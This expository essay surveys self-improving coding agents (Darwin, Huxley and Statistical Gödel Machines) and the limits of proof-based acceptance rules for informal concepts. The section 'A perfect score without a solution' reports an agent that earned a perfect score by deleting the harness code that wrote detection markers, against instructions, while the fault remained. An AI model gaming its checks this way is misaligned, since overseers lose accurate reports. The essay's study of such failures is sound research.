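The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to score higher than its parent, although Zhang and colleagues describe each change as empirically validated. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents later. The system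 cannot change its language model, the rules for the archive or the way it chooses parents.

Keeping weak agents was useful. The best agent in the main experiment descended from two that had scored lower than their parents. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent, or that used the original agent to make every change, did worse.

The system tested each agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it could do basic editing, and on a further 140 if it was among the best. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified (real faults in Python projects) had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The winning agent could edit single lines instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. These changes also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the search had not used. With that model,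 the original agent solved 19.0 per cent and the new one 59.5 per cent.

On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. The original agent scored almost the same on both, but the winning agent scored about 7 points lower on the full set. Some drop is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

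In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten mechanism turns the test logs into an instruction for the next change. Its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), can rewrite that mechanism too, and it works on tasks other than programming.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used their system on a fault in the language model. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result. For example, it reported that all tests had passed when it had not run any.

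To detect invented tool calls, the harness added special markers to its records whenever the model really used a tool. The model copied these markers when it imitated a tool call, so a checking program searched the model's text for them. In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by methods such as deleting invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after two changes by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The checker then found no markers, but the model still invented tool calls.

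The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it. Hiding the code reduces the problem but does not remove its cause. A lack of markers indicated honest tool use only while the harness was still writing them, and the agent could change the harness. The search then ranked the agent that had stopped the harness from writing markers above the one that had partly solved the problem.

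Requiring a proof would not have helped, because a Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could correctly prove that deleting the markers was an improvement. The researchers recognised the failure because they knew what the score was for, and nobody had put that knowledge into the score.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to develop, starts from the same agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine and also keeps the model and the search procedure fixed. It differs in how it chooses agents to modify. An agent that programs well may produce poor successors, so the system pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants, a group biologists would call a clade.

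Suppose agents A and B and their offspring each attempt 50 tasks. A solves 30 and its two offspring solve 20 and 22, while B solves 20 and its two offspring solve 28 and 30. A scores higher than B, but A's family solves 72 of 150 tasks (48 per cent) and B's solves 78 (52 per cent). The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to modify B next. It chooses partly at random, so that families with few results can still be chosen.

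Wang and colleagues checked how well such estimates matched the best score that an agent's descendants later reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, when they gave more weight to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.78 for the family estimate and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. Without that weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

| System | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
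|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Darwin | Polyglot, full set | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| Huxley | Polyglot, sample | 20.3 | 30.5 |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2 | 61.4 |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Lite, tasks not used in the search | 34.8 | 40.1 |

The two systems used different language models in these experiments, so their rows are not comparable. When both used the same models on the 60 tasks, the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 (56.7 per cent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32 (53.3 per cent), but the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half the computing time.

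On tasks not used in the search, its best agent scored 40.1 per cent, and a leading agent designed by people scored 39.6 per cent with the same model. The difference is one task out of 207. This supports the claim that the automatically designed agent matched a good human-designed one, but not that it was better.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system given the true prospects of each agent's descendants could act as a Gödel machine would. Their proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions, and that proofs use no resources. None of these assumptions holds for Schmidhuber's machine, so the theorem covers a much easier problem. Their actual system has only estimates of those prospects, and the theorem does not limit how much harm errors in the estimates can do.

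### A budget for mistakes

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues controls how often luck gets a change accepted. It leaves the search for changes to some other method and supplies only the acceptance rule, which has four steps:

1. The search uses development data to find a promising candidate.
2. The system freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
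3. It reserves part of a fixed error budget for this attempt.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data and installs the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved share.

Fresh data matter because the search chose the candidate for doing well on the development data, so part of that success may be luck. The budget matters because each further test is another chance for a worthless change to pass by luck. If a system tested 40 worthless changes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 87 per cent.

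Let δ be the total risk the designers will accept. One way to divide it is to give attempt k the share

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The shares add up to δ even if the series never ends, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. Failed attempts use up their shares too.

For example, let δ be 5 per cent. The system runs both versions on the same fresh tasks and counts only those that exactly one version solves. Suppose there are 20. If the candidate is no better than the current version, its chance of winning each one is at most one half, and its chance of winning 15 or more is at most 2.1 per cent.

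| Attempt | Share of the budget | Wins needed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 15 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 18 |

A result of 15 to 5 is therefore enough on the first attempt but not on the second. Wu and colleagues prove that, if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The proof adds up the shares, so the attempts need not be independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the score being tested never falls. The theorem does not guarantee progress, because a system that rejected every change would also satisfy it.

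The program may not rewrite the evaluator, the budget record or the code that controls access to the fresh data. The Gödel machine has no such restriction, but the example of the agent that deleted its markers shows why one is needed here.

### What the statistical rule gained and lost

Wu and colleagues first tried the rule on a problem where they could calculate the right answer: a program estimated 36 integrals and could change how finely it divided each interval. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A system that accepted any change that looked good on eight tasks made at least one harmful change in 76.5 per cent of the runs. A system using the statistical rule made none and ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7 against 75.8 per cent), but used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5 per cent level also produced no errors and needed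 less testing than the statistical rule. With a stricter standard of accuracy, even the first system made no mistakes, so the extra testing had no benefit.

In a second simulation, between 3 and 4 per cent of runs had a wrongly accepted change under separate tests, compared with at most 0.2 per cent under the budget. Almost all the errors the budget prevented were changes that made no difference. It also rejected more real improvements. In one setting with small effects, almost 18 improvements came up per run, of which separate tests accepted 1.3 and the budget accepted 0.3.

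The third experiment used a real neural network for classifying images. In 25,000 random draws, a candidate trained with a lower learning rate was right where the old network was wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the system installed the candidate. The next candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points higher than the installed network on the development data. On fresh draws, it was right where the installed network was wrong 401 times, and the reverse happened 405 times, so the system kept the installed network.

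Two attempts show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to measure its error rate. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count some improvements from their earlier experiments with image classification and a simulated lunar landing, because the plotted error bounds did not support those improvements.

Confirming a small improvement can take many comparisons. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper gives a formula for a number of comparisons that is enough for a simple test. For an 80 per cent chance of accepting a real improvement on the first attempt, about 2,000 comparisons are enough if the gain is 10 percentage points. If the gain is 1 point, the formula gives a hundred times as many. Better tests can use fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine tested each agent on at most 200 tasks.

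The shrinking shares also make later changes harder to accept. If there is a fixed limit on how strongly the data from one attempt can favour a change, the expected number of acceptances over an unlimited series of attempts is finite. The system therefore almost certainly stops changing eventually, though the theorem gives no useful estimate of when.

### When repeated change stays reliable

A self-modifying learner can also change what kinds of rule it can learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when it can still learn from examples after such a change. This depends on the *capacity* of the rules available to it. For yes-or-no questions, capacity is the size of the largest set of cases to which those rules can give every possible combination of answers.

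In one example, a learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and it is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases the learner's utility. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 different points, even labels chosen by coin toss, so at that degree a perfect fit to 20 examples gives no reason to expect the learner to classify the next one correctly.

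Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee for every possible source of data exactly when the full set of rules its changes can reach has a fixed limit on its capacity. They propose accepting a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and stays below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of data. The result concerns guarantees that hold for every source of data, but large neural networks often predict well in practice even though they have enough capacity to memorise random labels.

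In this model, the learner makes a change when it can *prove* that the change immediately raises its utility, which may only measure how well it fits the examples it already has. Such a proof does not prevent the learner from fitting noise. Schmidhuber's target theorem is less exposed to this problem because it covers the machine's whole remaining life.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from their failures. A change that fixes failed tasks may break others that used to work. If an agent fails 40 per cent of the time and a change may alter results on the other 60 per cent by 0.05 on average, the possible loss is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. To guarantee a net gain, the fixed failures must add more than 0.03 to the overall success rate.

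The rule estimates the two quantities from a sample of tasks, so it adds safety margins. Cai and colleagues prove that it rarely accepts a change whose true gain is below a calculated minimum, and that these minimum gains add up over a series of changes. The proof holds only if the tasks and scoring stay the same and fresh reference data is used after every change.

The rule stops working when an agent's score is close to perfect. If each task simply succeeds or fails and the permitted alteration is 0.05, an agent that succeeds on more than about 95 per cent of tasks has too few failures left to fix for the gain to outweigh the possible loss. A second rule uses each candidate's measured losses instead of the worst case, so it can confirm improvements above this level. However, in the worst case, halving the remaining distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of test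 runs that the theorem requires.

Cai and colleagues tested three ways of generating changes on a set of data-science programming tasks. By later estimates, which had wide margins of error, between 26 and 39 per cent of the changes met their target for improvement. The acceptance rule had approved two of the 288 changes. One rejected change had an estimated contribution of 0.146 from repaired failures, above the required 0.05, but with only 48 validation tasks the lower bound of the estimate was 0.038. Further runs confirmed that this change was an improvement.

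They also construct a case in which a real improvement leaves the agent unable to make further improvements. Their test would accept this change because it compares only present scores. A Gödel machine's target theorem would account for the lost opportunities. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is meant to detect such agents from their descendants' results.

### Proof and testing compared

| Rule | What it can wrongly accept | What it misses | Main cost | What people must specify first |
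|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | changes that are better only according to false axioms or a badly chosen goal | improvements with no proof, or none found in time | searching for proofs | axioms about the machine, its environment and its goal |
| Success-story algorithm | changes that happened to precede better times | good changes that preceded worse times | reward lost before a bad change is undone | a reward signal and a rule for checkpoints |
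| Benchmark search | changes that raise the score by luck or by a loophole | abilities that the tasks do not test | running many agents on many tasks | tasks, a score and a search procedure |
| Statistical certificate | loopholes in the score, and with a limited probability changes that do not raise it | small improvements | fresh data for every attempt | a score, a sampling method, an error budget and a protected evaluator |

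Testing requires much less knowledge of the environment than proof does. In the earlier sorting example, a test could time both routines on a random sample of the lists that arrive, without any axiom about how many are long. The result holds for lists like those in the sample, but becomes unreliable if users start sending shorter ones.

A test can also use a judgement that nobody has formalised. The robot's owner could not define "frighten", but she could show people recordings of the old and new ways of approaching a house and ask which is more frightening. If people judged the new way less frightening in 15 of the 20 comparisons where they had a preference, the statistical rule would accept it on a first attempt with a 5 per cent budget. The formal part of the test contains only the count of answers, while the people answering supply the concept, much as the owner does when she sends a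 reward signal in Schmidhuber's design.

The guarantee then covers only those answers and the kinds of encounter in the recordings. If the owner filmed only by day, the guarantee does not cover visits at night. If the people she asked mistook politeness for calm, the test results would contain the same mistake.

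## Why concepts not yet formalised fall outside the proof rule

In a Gödel machine, every premise of a proof must be a sentence in the language of the axiom system A. The machine therefore cannot prove that a change is worthwhile if the change's merit lies in a concept that has no formula yet. A statistical test can use such a concept by relying on people who understand it.

### The argument

1. A rewrite happens only when the instruction check() finds a target theorem.
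2. A target theorem, like every other line of a proof, is a string of symbols from one finite alphabet, which the designers choose along with A.
3. Observation adds no symbols. The instruction state2theorem produces lines of a single form, which record that certain bits had certain values at a certain cycle.
4. So if nobody has expressed a concept in this alphabet, no line of any proof is about that concept.
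5. A change whose merit lies in the concept then has two possible fates. If the axioms contain nothing in the concept's place, the machine gives the merit no weight and ignores the change, unless the change also pays in some other way. If the axioms contain a substitute, the machine judges the change by the substitute.

The first three steps describe the design as Schmidhuber published it. The last two are inferences from it that he does not draw himself.

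Observation adds no concepts even when the input is language. Suppose a neighbour types the word "fear" on a robot's keypad. In the usual eight-bit code, state2theorem could record

s[101:132](9000) = 01100110 01100101 01100001 01110010.

This theorem describes 32 bits of memory. The machine could store a dictionary in the same way and prove how often the word occurs in it, but this would give it no premise about anyone being afraid.

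Schmidhuber's alphabet also includes spare names, such as c₁ and f₁, which designers can use for anything. A spare name does not help until an axiom mentions it. By a standard result of logic, if none of a theory's axioms mention a name, the theory can prove something about that name only if it can prove the same about everything.

A switchprog may install a new alphabet with new axioms, but the machine has to justify the installation using the old alphabet and axioms. The claim "this rewrite frightens fewer people" cannot yet be stated in the language of the old axiom system, A. This differs from the problem of unprovable sentences such as "A is consistent", which can be stated in A's language but not proved in A.

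The argument does not cover every change that people explain with an undefined concept. An engineer might find a faster sorting routine through a mental picture that she cannot put into words. If the routine needs fewer steps on every list, this can be proved by counting steps, without formalising her picture.

The reason the formula is missing also affects what the machine can do. Schmidhuber does not distinguish the four cases below, which again come from applying textbook logic to his design.

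### Definable, but not yet defined

Suppose many of the lists a machine sorts are already nearly in order, but nobody has defined "nearly in order". A good definition would count the pairs of items that are in the wrong order. The list 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 has two such pairs, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 has ten. A simple routine called insertion sort moves each item left, one place at a time, until it meets one that is no larger. Each move corrects one wrong pair, so sorting a list of n items with k wrong pairs takes roughly n + k steps.

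Arithmetic can already express all of this. The machine's language has no word for "nearly in order", but such a word would only be an abbreviation. The machine can still prove how insertion sort behaves on such lists, and can install it if the other axioms supply the rest of the target theorem.

Adding an abbreviation produces what logicians call a *definitional extension*. If δ(x) is a formula in the old symbols, the extension has one new symbol D and one new axiom:

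∀x ( D(x) ↔ δ(x) ).

Replacing D with δ throughout a proof removes D. The new axiom then becomes ∀x ( δ(x) ↔ δ(x) ), which is provable in logic alone, and every other step remains valid. So if the extension proves a sentence in the old symbols, the old theory proves it too.

Abbreviations can still save a great deal of work. Suppose a first definition is followed by 30 more, each of which uses the previous one twice. If the last is written out in full by direct substitution, it contains the first 2^30 times, more than a billion. A machine that had to write this out might run out of time or memory, while the abbreviated version fits on a page. Because the utility function counts computing time, a Gödel machine could in principle prove that installing the abbreviations is worthwhile. The proof rule can therefore accommodate concepts of this kind, though the machine still has to find the useful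 definitions among the useless ones.

A new *basic* concept, unlike an abbreviation, is not defined by formulas the theory already has. Suppose someone proposes the symbol Afraid(n, t), for "n is afraid at cycle t", with the axiom that people who scream and run away from the robot are afraid. Even if the old theory has formulas for screaming and running away, it cannot prove this axiom. The old axioms do not mention Afraid, so they fit equally well whether the symbol stands for being afraid, being asleep or being left-handed. The reason for choosing one of these meanings has to come from someone who knows what the symbol is for.

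### Impossible to define in the machine's own language

Some concepts cannot be defined in a given language. For example, Tarski's theorem shows that arithmetical truth cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic.

Suppose a designer wants the machine to prefer rewrites that leave it with fewer false theorems. The machine needs no concept of truth for a single sentence, because it can prove that the valve is open without proving that "the valve is open" is true. But the designer's goal concerns all the theorems at once, so the machine has to use a substitute for truth. Provability doesn't work, because every theorem is provable. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences with a limited number of quantifiers (phrases such as "for all n" and "there is an n"), but a machine that used truth for sentences with up to ten quantifiers would miss false theorems with more.

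A richer language can supply the missing concept, and this can be useful even by the machine's existing standard. For example, we can extend Peano arithmetic with a symbol for truth, add the usual axioms (such as that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are), and allow the symbol in proofs by induction. The extended theory proves that all the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Its consistency can be stated in the original symbols, but Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove it.

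In an earlier example, a machine wasted a tenth of its cycles looking for a contradiction in its axioms, because it could not prove that dropping the search would gain it 10 units. If its theory A is Peano arithmetic plus a few axioms about the machine, adding axioms for truth in A's language would let it prove A consistent and drop the search. But it would first have to prove in A that adding them raises its utility. That depends on whether the search would ever have succeeded, so the proof would again have to show in A that A is consistent.

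### A formula with no link to the world

Formal languages are usually expressive enough to state the concepts a designer needs. Set theory has only one basic symbol besides those of logic, ∈ for "is a member of", yet mathematicians can use it to define nearly everything they study, including numbers, probabilities, programs and the truth of arithmetical sentences. Set theory cannot define truth for its own language, but this limit affects few of the concepts that designers care about. The designer still has to decide which of the endlessly many possible formulas to use and how to connect it to things outside the machine.

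Acoustics defines the level of a sound in decibels as 20 log₁₀(p/p₀), where p is the sound pressure and p₀ is a reference pressure of 20 micropascals. A machine with this formula can prove that doubling the pressure adds about 6 decibels. But if no axiom connects p with the machine's memory or its surroundings, the machine cannot prove that a rewrite would make a robot quieter, so it does not make changes whose only benefit is to reduce noise.

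The designers may add an axiom that equates p with the reading of a microphone at the owner's front door. The machine then evaluates rewrites by the noise at that door. It would accept a rewrite that sent the robot past the neighbours' bedroom windows instead if it could prove that this would lower the reading.

### A concept that people are still working out

People often use a concept while still deciding what it should mean. Suppose a system's self-theory, its account of what it is, how it works and what it is for, includes the sentence "I should become only what I would endorse on reflection". A person who said this about herself would have some idea of what it excludes, such as a decision made in panic. She probably could not say how long the reflection should last, how much she should know beforehand, or whether a later self with different values could still do the reflecting for her,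 and thinking about these questions is part of the reflection.

A Gödel machine would not make a change whose only merit was that the system would endorse it on reflection, because its axioms describe its hardware, code, surroundings and goal but do not include the concept of such endorsement. Proofs about what its code does cannot supply this concept, which concerns what the system ought to become.

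The designers could supply a substitute, such as counting a change as endorsed if the initial solver e(1), given a description of the change and a billion cycles to consider it, outputs 1. This condition is exact, so the machine can prove things about it. But it fixes the standard at whatever e(1) would conclude, and nothing the system later learns about how to reflect can alter the result. If the condition refers to the *current* solver instead, a rewrite that makes the solver output 1 for everything makes every later change count as endorsed. If the utility function rewards endorsement, the machine may well be able to prove that this rewrite is an improvement.

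Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, observes that in Gödel's construction, and in formal theories of truth and provability, the way a sentence refers to itself stays fixed. A system that revises how it describes itself lacks that stability. Perrier also models a system's states as vectors and proves that a change in how the system tells its parts apart generally also changes its description of itself. The proof is elementary algebra and is only as informative as the vector model, but the observation about self-reference does not depend on it.

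### "Effective method" before 1936

Mathematicians used the concept of an effective method for decades before they had a definition that almost all of them accepted. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a similar procedure to decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. Hilbert had no formal account of which operations to allow (Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008, *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*). He evidently meant operations that a mathematician could carry out mechanically, without ingenuity.

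A proof-governed machine given the axioms of set theory in 1930 could have found particular methods and proved them correct. In 1929, for example, Mojżesz Presburger gave a procedure that decides every sentence about the addition of whole numbers. Verifying such a procedure means proving that it always stops with the right answer, which requires no general definition of "method".

Proving that a problem has *no* effective method is different, because the proof has to cover every method. Set theory could already express the definition of "effective method" that later succeeded, but the machine would have had no premise for picking it out from countless others.

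A plausible substitute was available. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem had introduced the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds it settles before each loop begins. For some time, people thought that these were all the functions anyone could calculate. Then in 1928 Ackermann described a function that grows too fast to be one of them. A later, simpler version has three rules:

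A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n)).

Anyone can apply these rules with pencil and paper. They give A(2, 3) = 9 and A(3, 3) = 61, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

If its designers had defined "effective" as "primitive recursive", the machine could have proved that Ackermann's function is not effective. If its goal had rewarded only calculating effective functions, it would have had no reason to accept a rewrite that let it calculate that function. No contradiction would have revealed the mistake, because the theorem follows from the definition. Mathematicians concluded that the definition was too narrow because they could see how to calculate the function.

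In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the *recursive* functions, a wider class that Gödel had defined a few years earlier. Logicians call this claim Church's thesis. Emil Post objected that Church had disguised a discovery about human limits as a definition, and that the discovery needed "continual verification".

Alan Turing gave a better reason for the claim in the same year. He analysed what a person does when calculating on paper:

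- The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at once, and has to look again to see more.
- There are only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart.
- Only finitely many states of mind matter, for a similar reason. Someone who needs more can make notes.
- Every operation breaks down into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further.
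- The paper might as well be a single strip of squares.

A very simple machine can imitate such a person step by step. Church conceded that Turing's version made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident, and Gödel thought Turing had established it beyond doubt. Turing was more modest. The logician Moschovakis quotes his view that such arguments "are bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but considers them pivotal in the thesis's quick acceptance.

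Turing machines, recursive functions and many later models of computation compute the same functions. A proof-governed machine could have found the proofs of this, which are ordinary mathematics. But the proofs do not show that this shared class is the right formalisation of computability. The logician Georg Kreisel raised this problem when he asked of such agreement, "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" (quoted by Dershowitz and Gurevich).

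Whether Church's thesis can be proved is still disputed, because one side of it is an informal notion. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a post to a foundations of mathematics mailing list, argues that any such proof contains a non-mathematical step, in which someone affirms that the precise concept stands in the right relation to the informal one. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, argues that some results about informal concepts can be proved. His example is the textbook argument that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, which he calls "a mathematical proof by any sane standard".

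A formal theory can prove that Ackermann's function obeys its three defining rules and is not primitive recursive. To conclude that some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, we also need the premise that a person could calculate Ackermann's function by following those rules. People accept this premise without proof because it is so obvious, but a Gödel machine could use it only if someone supplied it as an axiom.

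### Explication and open texture

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of an informal concept by an exact one *explication*. In 1950 he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws or theorems) and as simple as the other three requirements allow. The similarity need not be perfect. Zoologists departed from common usage when they stopped counting whales as fish, but they could say more about the new concept than about the old one. Carnap thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory but not, in any exact sense, right or wrong, because the old concept is too inexact to check it against.

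Carnap required an explication to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. He did not consider Gödel machines, but such a machine could check that a proposed definition is a formula, count the theorems that use it and measure its length. It could not compare the formula with the old, unformalised concept. The other three requirements are not enough, since the definition of a prime number meets them all but does not explicate fear.

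In a 1945 essay, Friedrich Waismann gave a reason why most concepts about the world never receive a final definition. He asked what we would say about an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had certainly died. Our concept of a cat doesn't determine whether such an animal is a cat, because nobody had such cases in mind. Waismann called this *open texture*. A concept can have open texture without being vague in any case that has come up so far.

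Defining a concept as a formula over input bits settles these questions in advance. Suppose a robot's owner defines fear as a scream above 80 decibels, and a year later a neighbour buys a parrot that screams whenever the robot passes. The formula counts this as fear. The owner might consider whether frightening a parrot matters, and so understand better what she had wanted, but the machine would subtract the penalty and prefer routes that avoid the parrot.

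### Can a proof fix an informal notion?

In 1967 Kreisel published a proof that an informal notion and a formal one coincide, which seems to do what the machine cannot.

The notion is logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words mean. Kreisel considered arguments in first-order logic, which uses words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some" to talk about individual things. In Smith's version, the reasoning runs as follows:

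1. If an argument has a derivation in a standard proof system, it is valid, because each rule of the system plainly preserves truth.
2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the whole numbers. A counterexample reinterprets the argument's words so that they are about numbers, and makes the premises true and the conclusion false.
3. If an argument has no counterexample among the whole numbers, it has a derivation. This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

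The argument "every robot has an owner, so someone owns every robot" is not valid. If "robot" meant "number" and "owner" meant "larger number", the premise would be true, because every number has a larger one, but the conclusion would be false, because no number is larger than every number.

The informal notion therefore lies between two precise ones that are in fact the same, which is why philosophers call this a *squeezing argument*. The argument is good, but only its third step is a theorem in precise terms. The first two steps use the word "valid", and people accept them because they understand what the word means.

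Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct Kreisel's argument as a derivation. They add a symbol for the informal notion to the language and take the argument's first two steps as premises. A Gödel machine with those premises could easily complete the derivation. Some of Kreisel's other arguments require a wholly new concept. Dean and Kurokawa observe that formal rigour alone presumably cannot provide one, since the existing theories have no symbol for it and no axioms about it. Kreisel held that formal rigour has no bearing on how people find or choose their rules and concepts.

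Smith adds that the squeeze works only after people have refined the informal notion. Everyday ideas about validity do not settle whether a contradiction implies everything, or whether "the cup contains water" implies "the cup contains H₂O", and people could decide such questions in several ways. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* argues that even after they have decided, arguments of this type do not single out one informal notion of validity.

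Kreisel's method shows that a concept can be useful in proofs before it has a definition. Suppose designers add the symbol Afraid with two axioms: people who scream and run away from the robot are afraid of it, and people who have never been within a kilometre of it are not. The machine could then prove that staying a kilometre away from everyone frightens nobody. It could not prove whether a slow approach across the lawn frightens anyone, because neither axiom covers that case. The completeness theorem rules out such uncovered cases for validity, but no theorem does so for fear.

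Dershowitz and Gurevich try to derive Church's thesis from axioms, as Gödel reportedly suggested someone might. In outline, their four postulates are:

- An algorithm moves through a sequence of separate states, each of which determines the next.
- A state is a mathematical structure, consisting of objects and operations on them. Only the operations matter, not what the objects are.
- A fixed, finite description governs every step, so no step can explore an unlimited part of the state.
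- The only operations available at the start are undeniably computable ones.

They prove that any algorithm on whole numbers that satisfies these postulates computes a recursive function. A machine whose axioms include set theory could prove this too, but it could not prove that every method a person would recognise as effective satisfies the postulates, because "recognise as effective" is still informal.

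Dershowitz and Gurevich accept that the debate is now about the postulates. Anyone who believes in an effective method for a non-recursive function has to reject at least one of them, so the continual verification that Post wanted can focus on them. This is progress, because four narrow claims are easier to examine than one broad claim. The postulates exclude methods that toss coins or consult their surroundings halfway through, which fits the notion of an effective method that Church and Turing had in mind but might not fit a later one.

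In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, Smith (2010) also defends an informal proof of the thesis, and admits that this is "very much the minority line". Even if he is right, the proof must start from premises about what people mean by a calculation, and a machine has those premises only if someone writes them down.

### Is a concept without a formula a goal at all?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the machine misses nothing, because its goal is defined by its utility function u. If a change is better only in terms of a concept that has no place in u, it isn't better by that standard, and ignoring it is correct. On this view, an owner who cannot say what "frighten" means has not yet given the machine a goal that involves it.

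The owner chose u to get something she already wanted, so u can be the wrong formula even though the machine makes no mistake by the standard of u. She can discover that she chose badly, for instance when she learns that a neighbour has stopped going outdoors.

In 1900 Hilbert asked for a process to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has integer solutions, but he did not say exactly what a process was. His question guided people's work before anyone had defined its terms. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such process exists, using the definition of an algorithm from 1936. Mathematicians accepted this as the answer to Hilbert's question, although he could not have used that definition when he asked it.

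The objection also leaves out concepts that serve a goal which already has a formula. Axioms for truth would have gained the machine that searches for contradictions 10 units by its existing utility function. The claim that installing them would increase utility is a sentence in the old language, and it is true if A is consistent. A person can argue for it on the grounds that A's axioms are true and its rules of inference lead only from truths to truths. The machine cannot state that argument in A, because the argument needs a concept of truth that A's language cannot define.

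## Ways of bringing a new concept into an acceptance rule

No proof from a machine's axioms can introduce a concept that those axioms lack. Researchers have tried to bring in such concepts by translating an old goal into a new description of the world, writing the missing definition, letting a system extend its own theory, and using ordinary language to judge changes to the system. Each method includes at least one step that nobody has proved correct.

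### Translating an old goal

A goal can stop making sense when a system improves its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent built on classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

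De Blanc's method matches the states of the new model with those of the old one. A match φ assigns to each new state s a set of probabilities over the old states r. The utility of the new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r).

The method chooses φ together with a match ψ in the other direction, so that each model can stand in for the other. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. The search therefore looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

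Σ_x [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the old and new models' probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A₀ and A₁ contain their probabilities for observations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is 0 when they are equal. (The formula printed in the paper differs in its last two terms. This version follows the explanation in the text.)

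De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best match in ten runs of the search was roughly this:

| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
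| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

If the old goal was to stand at the right end, the new right end gets a utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, which seems correct. The translation is still imperfect. Moving right from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 4, but the prediction through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 per cent. Some errors of this kind are unavoidable because the two corridors have different lengths.

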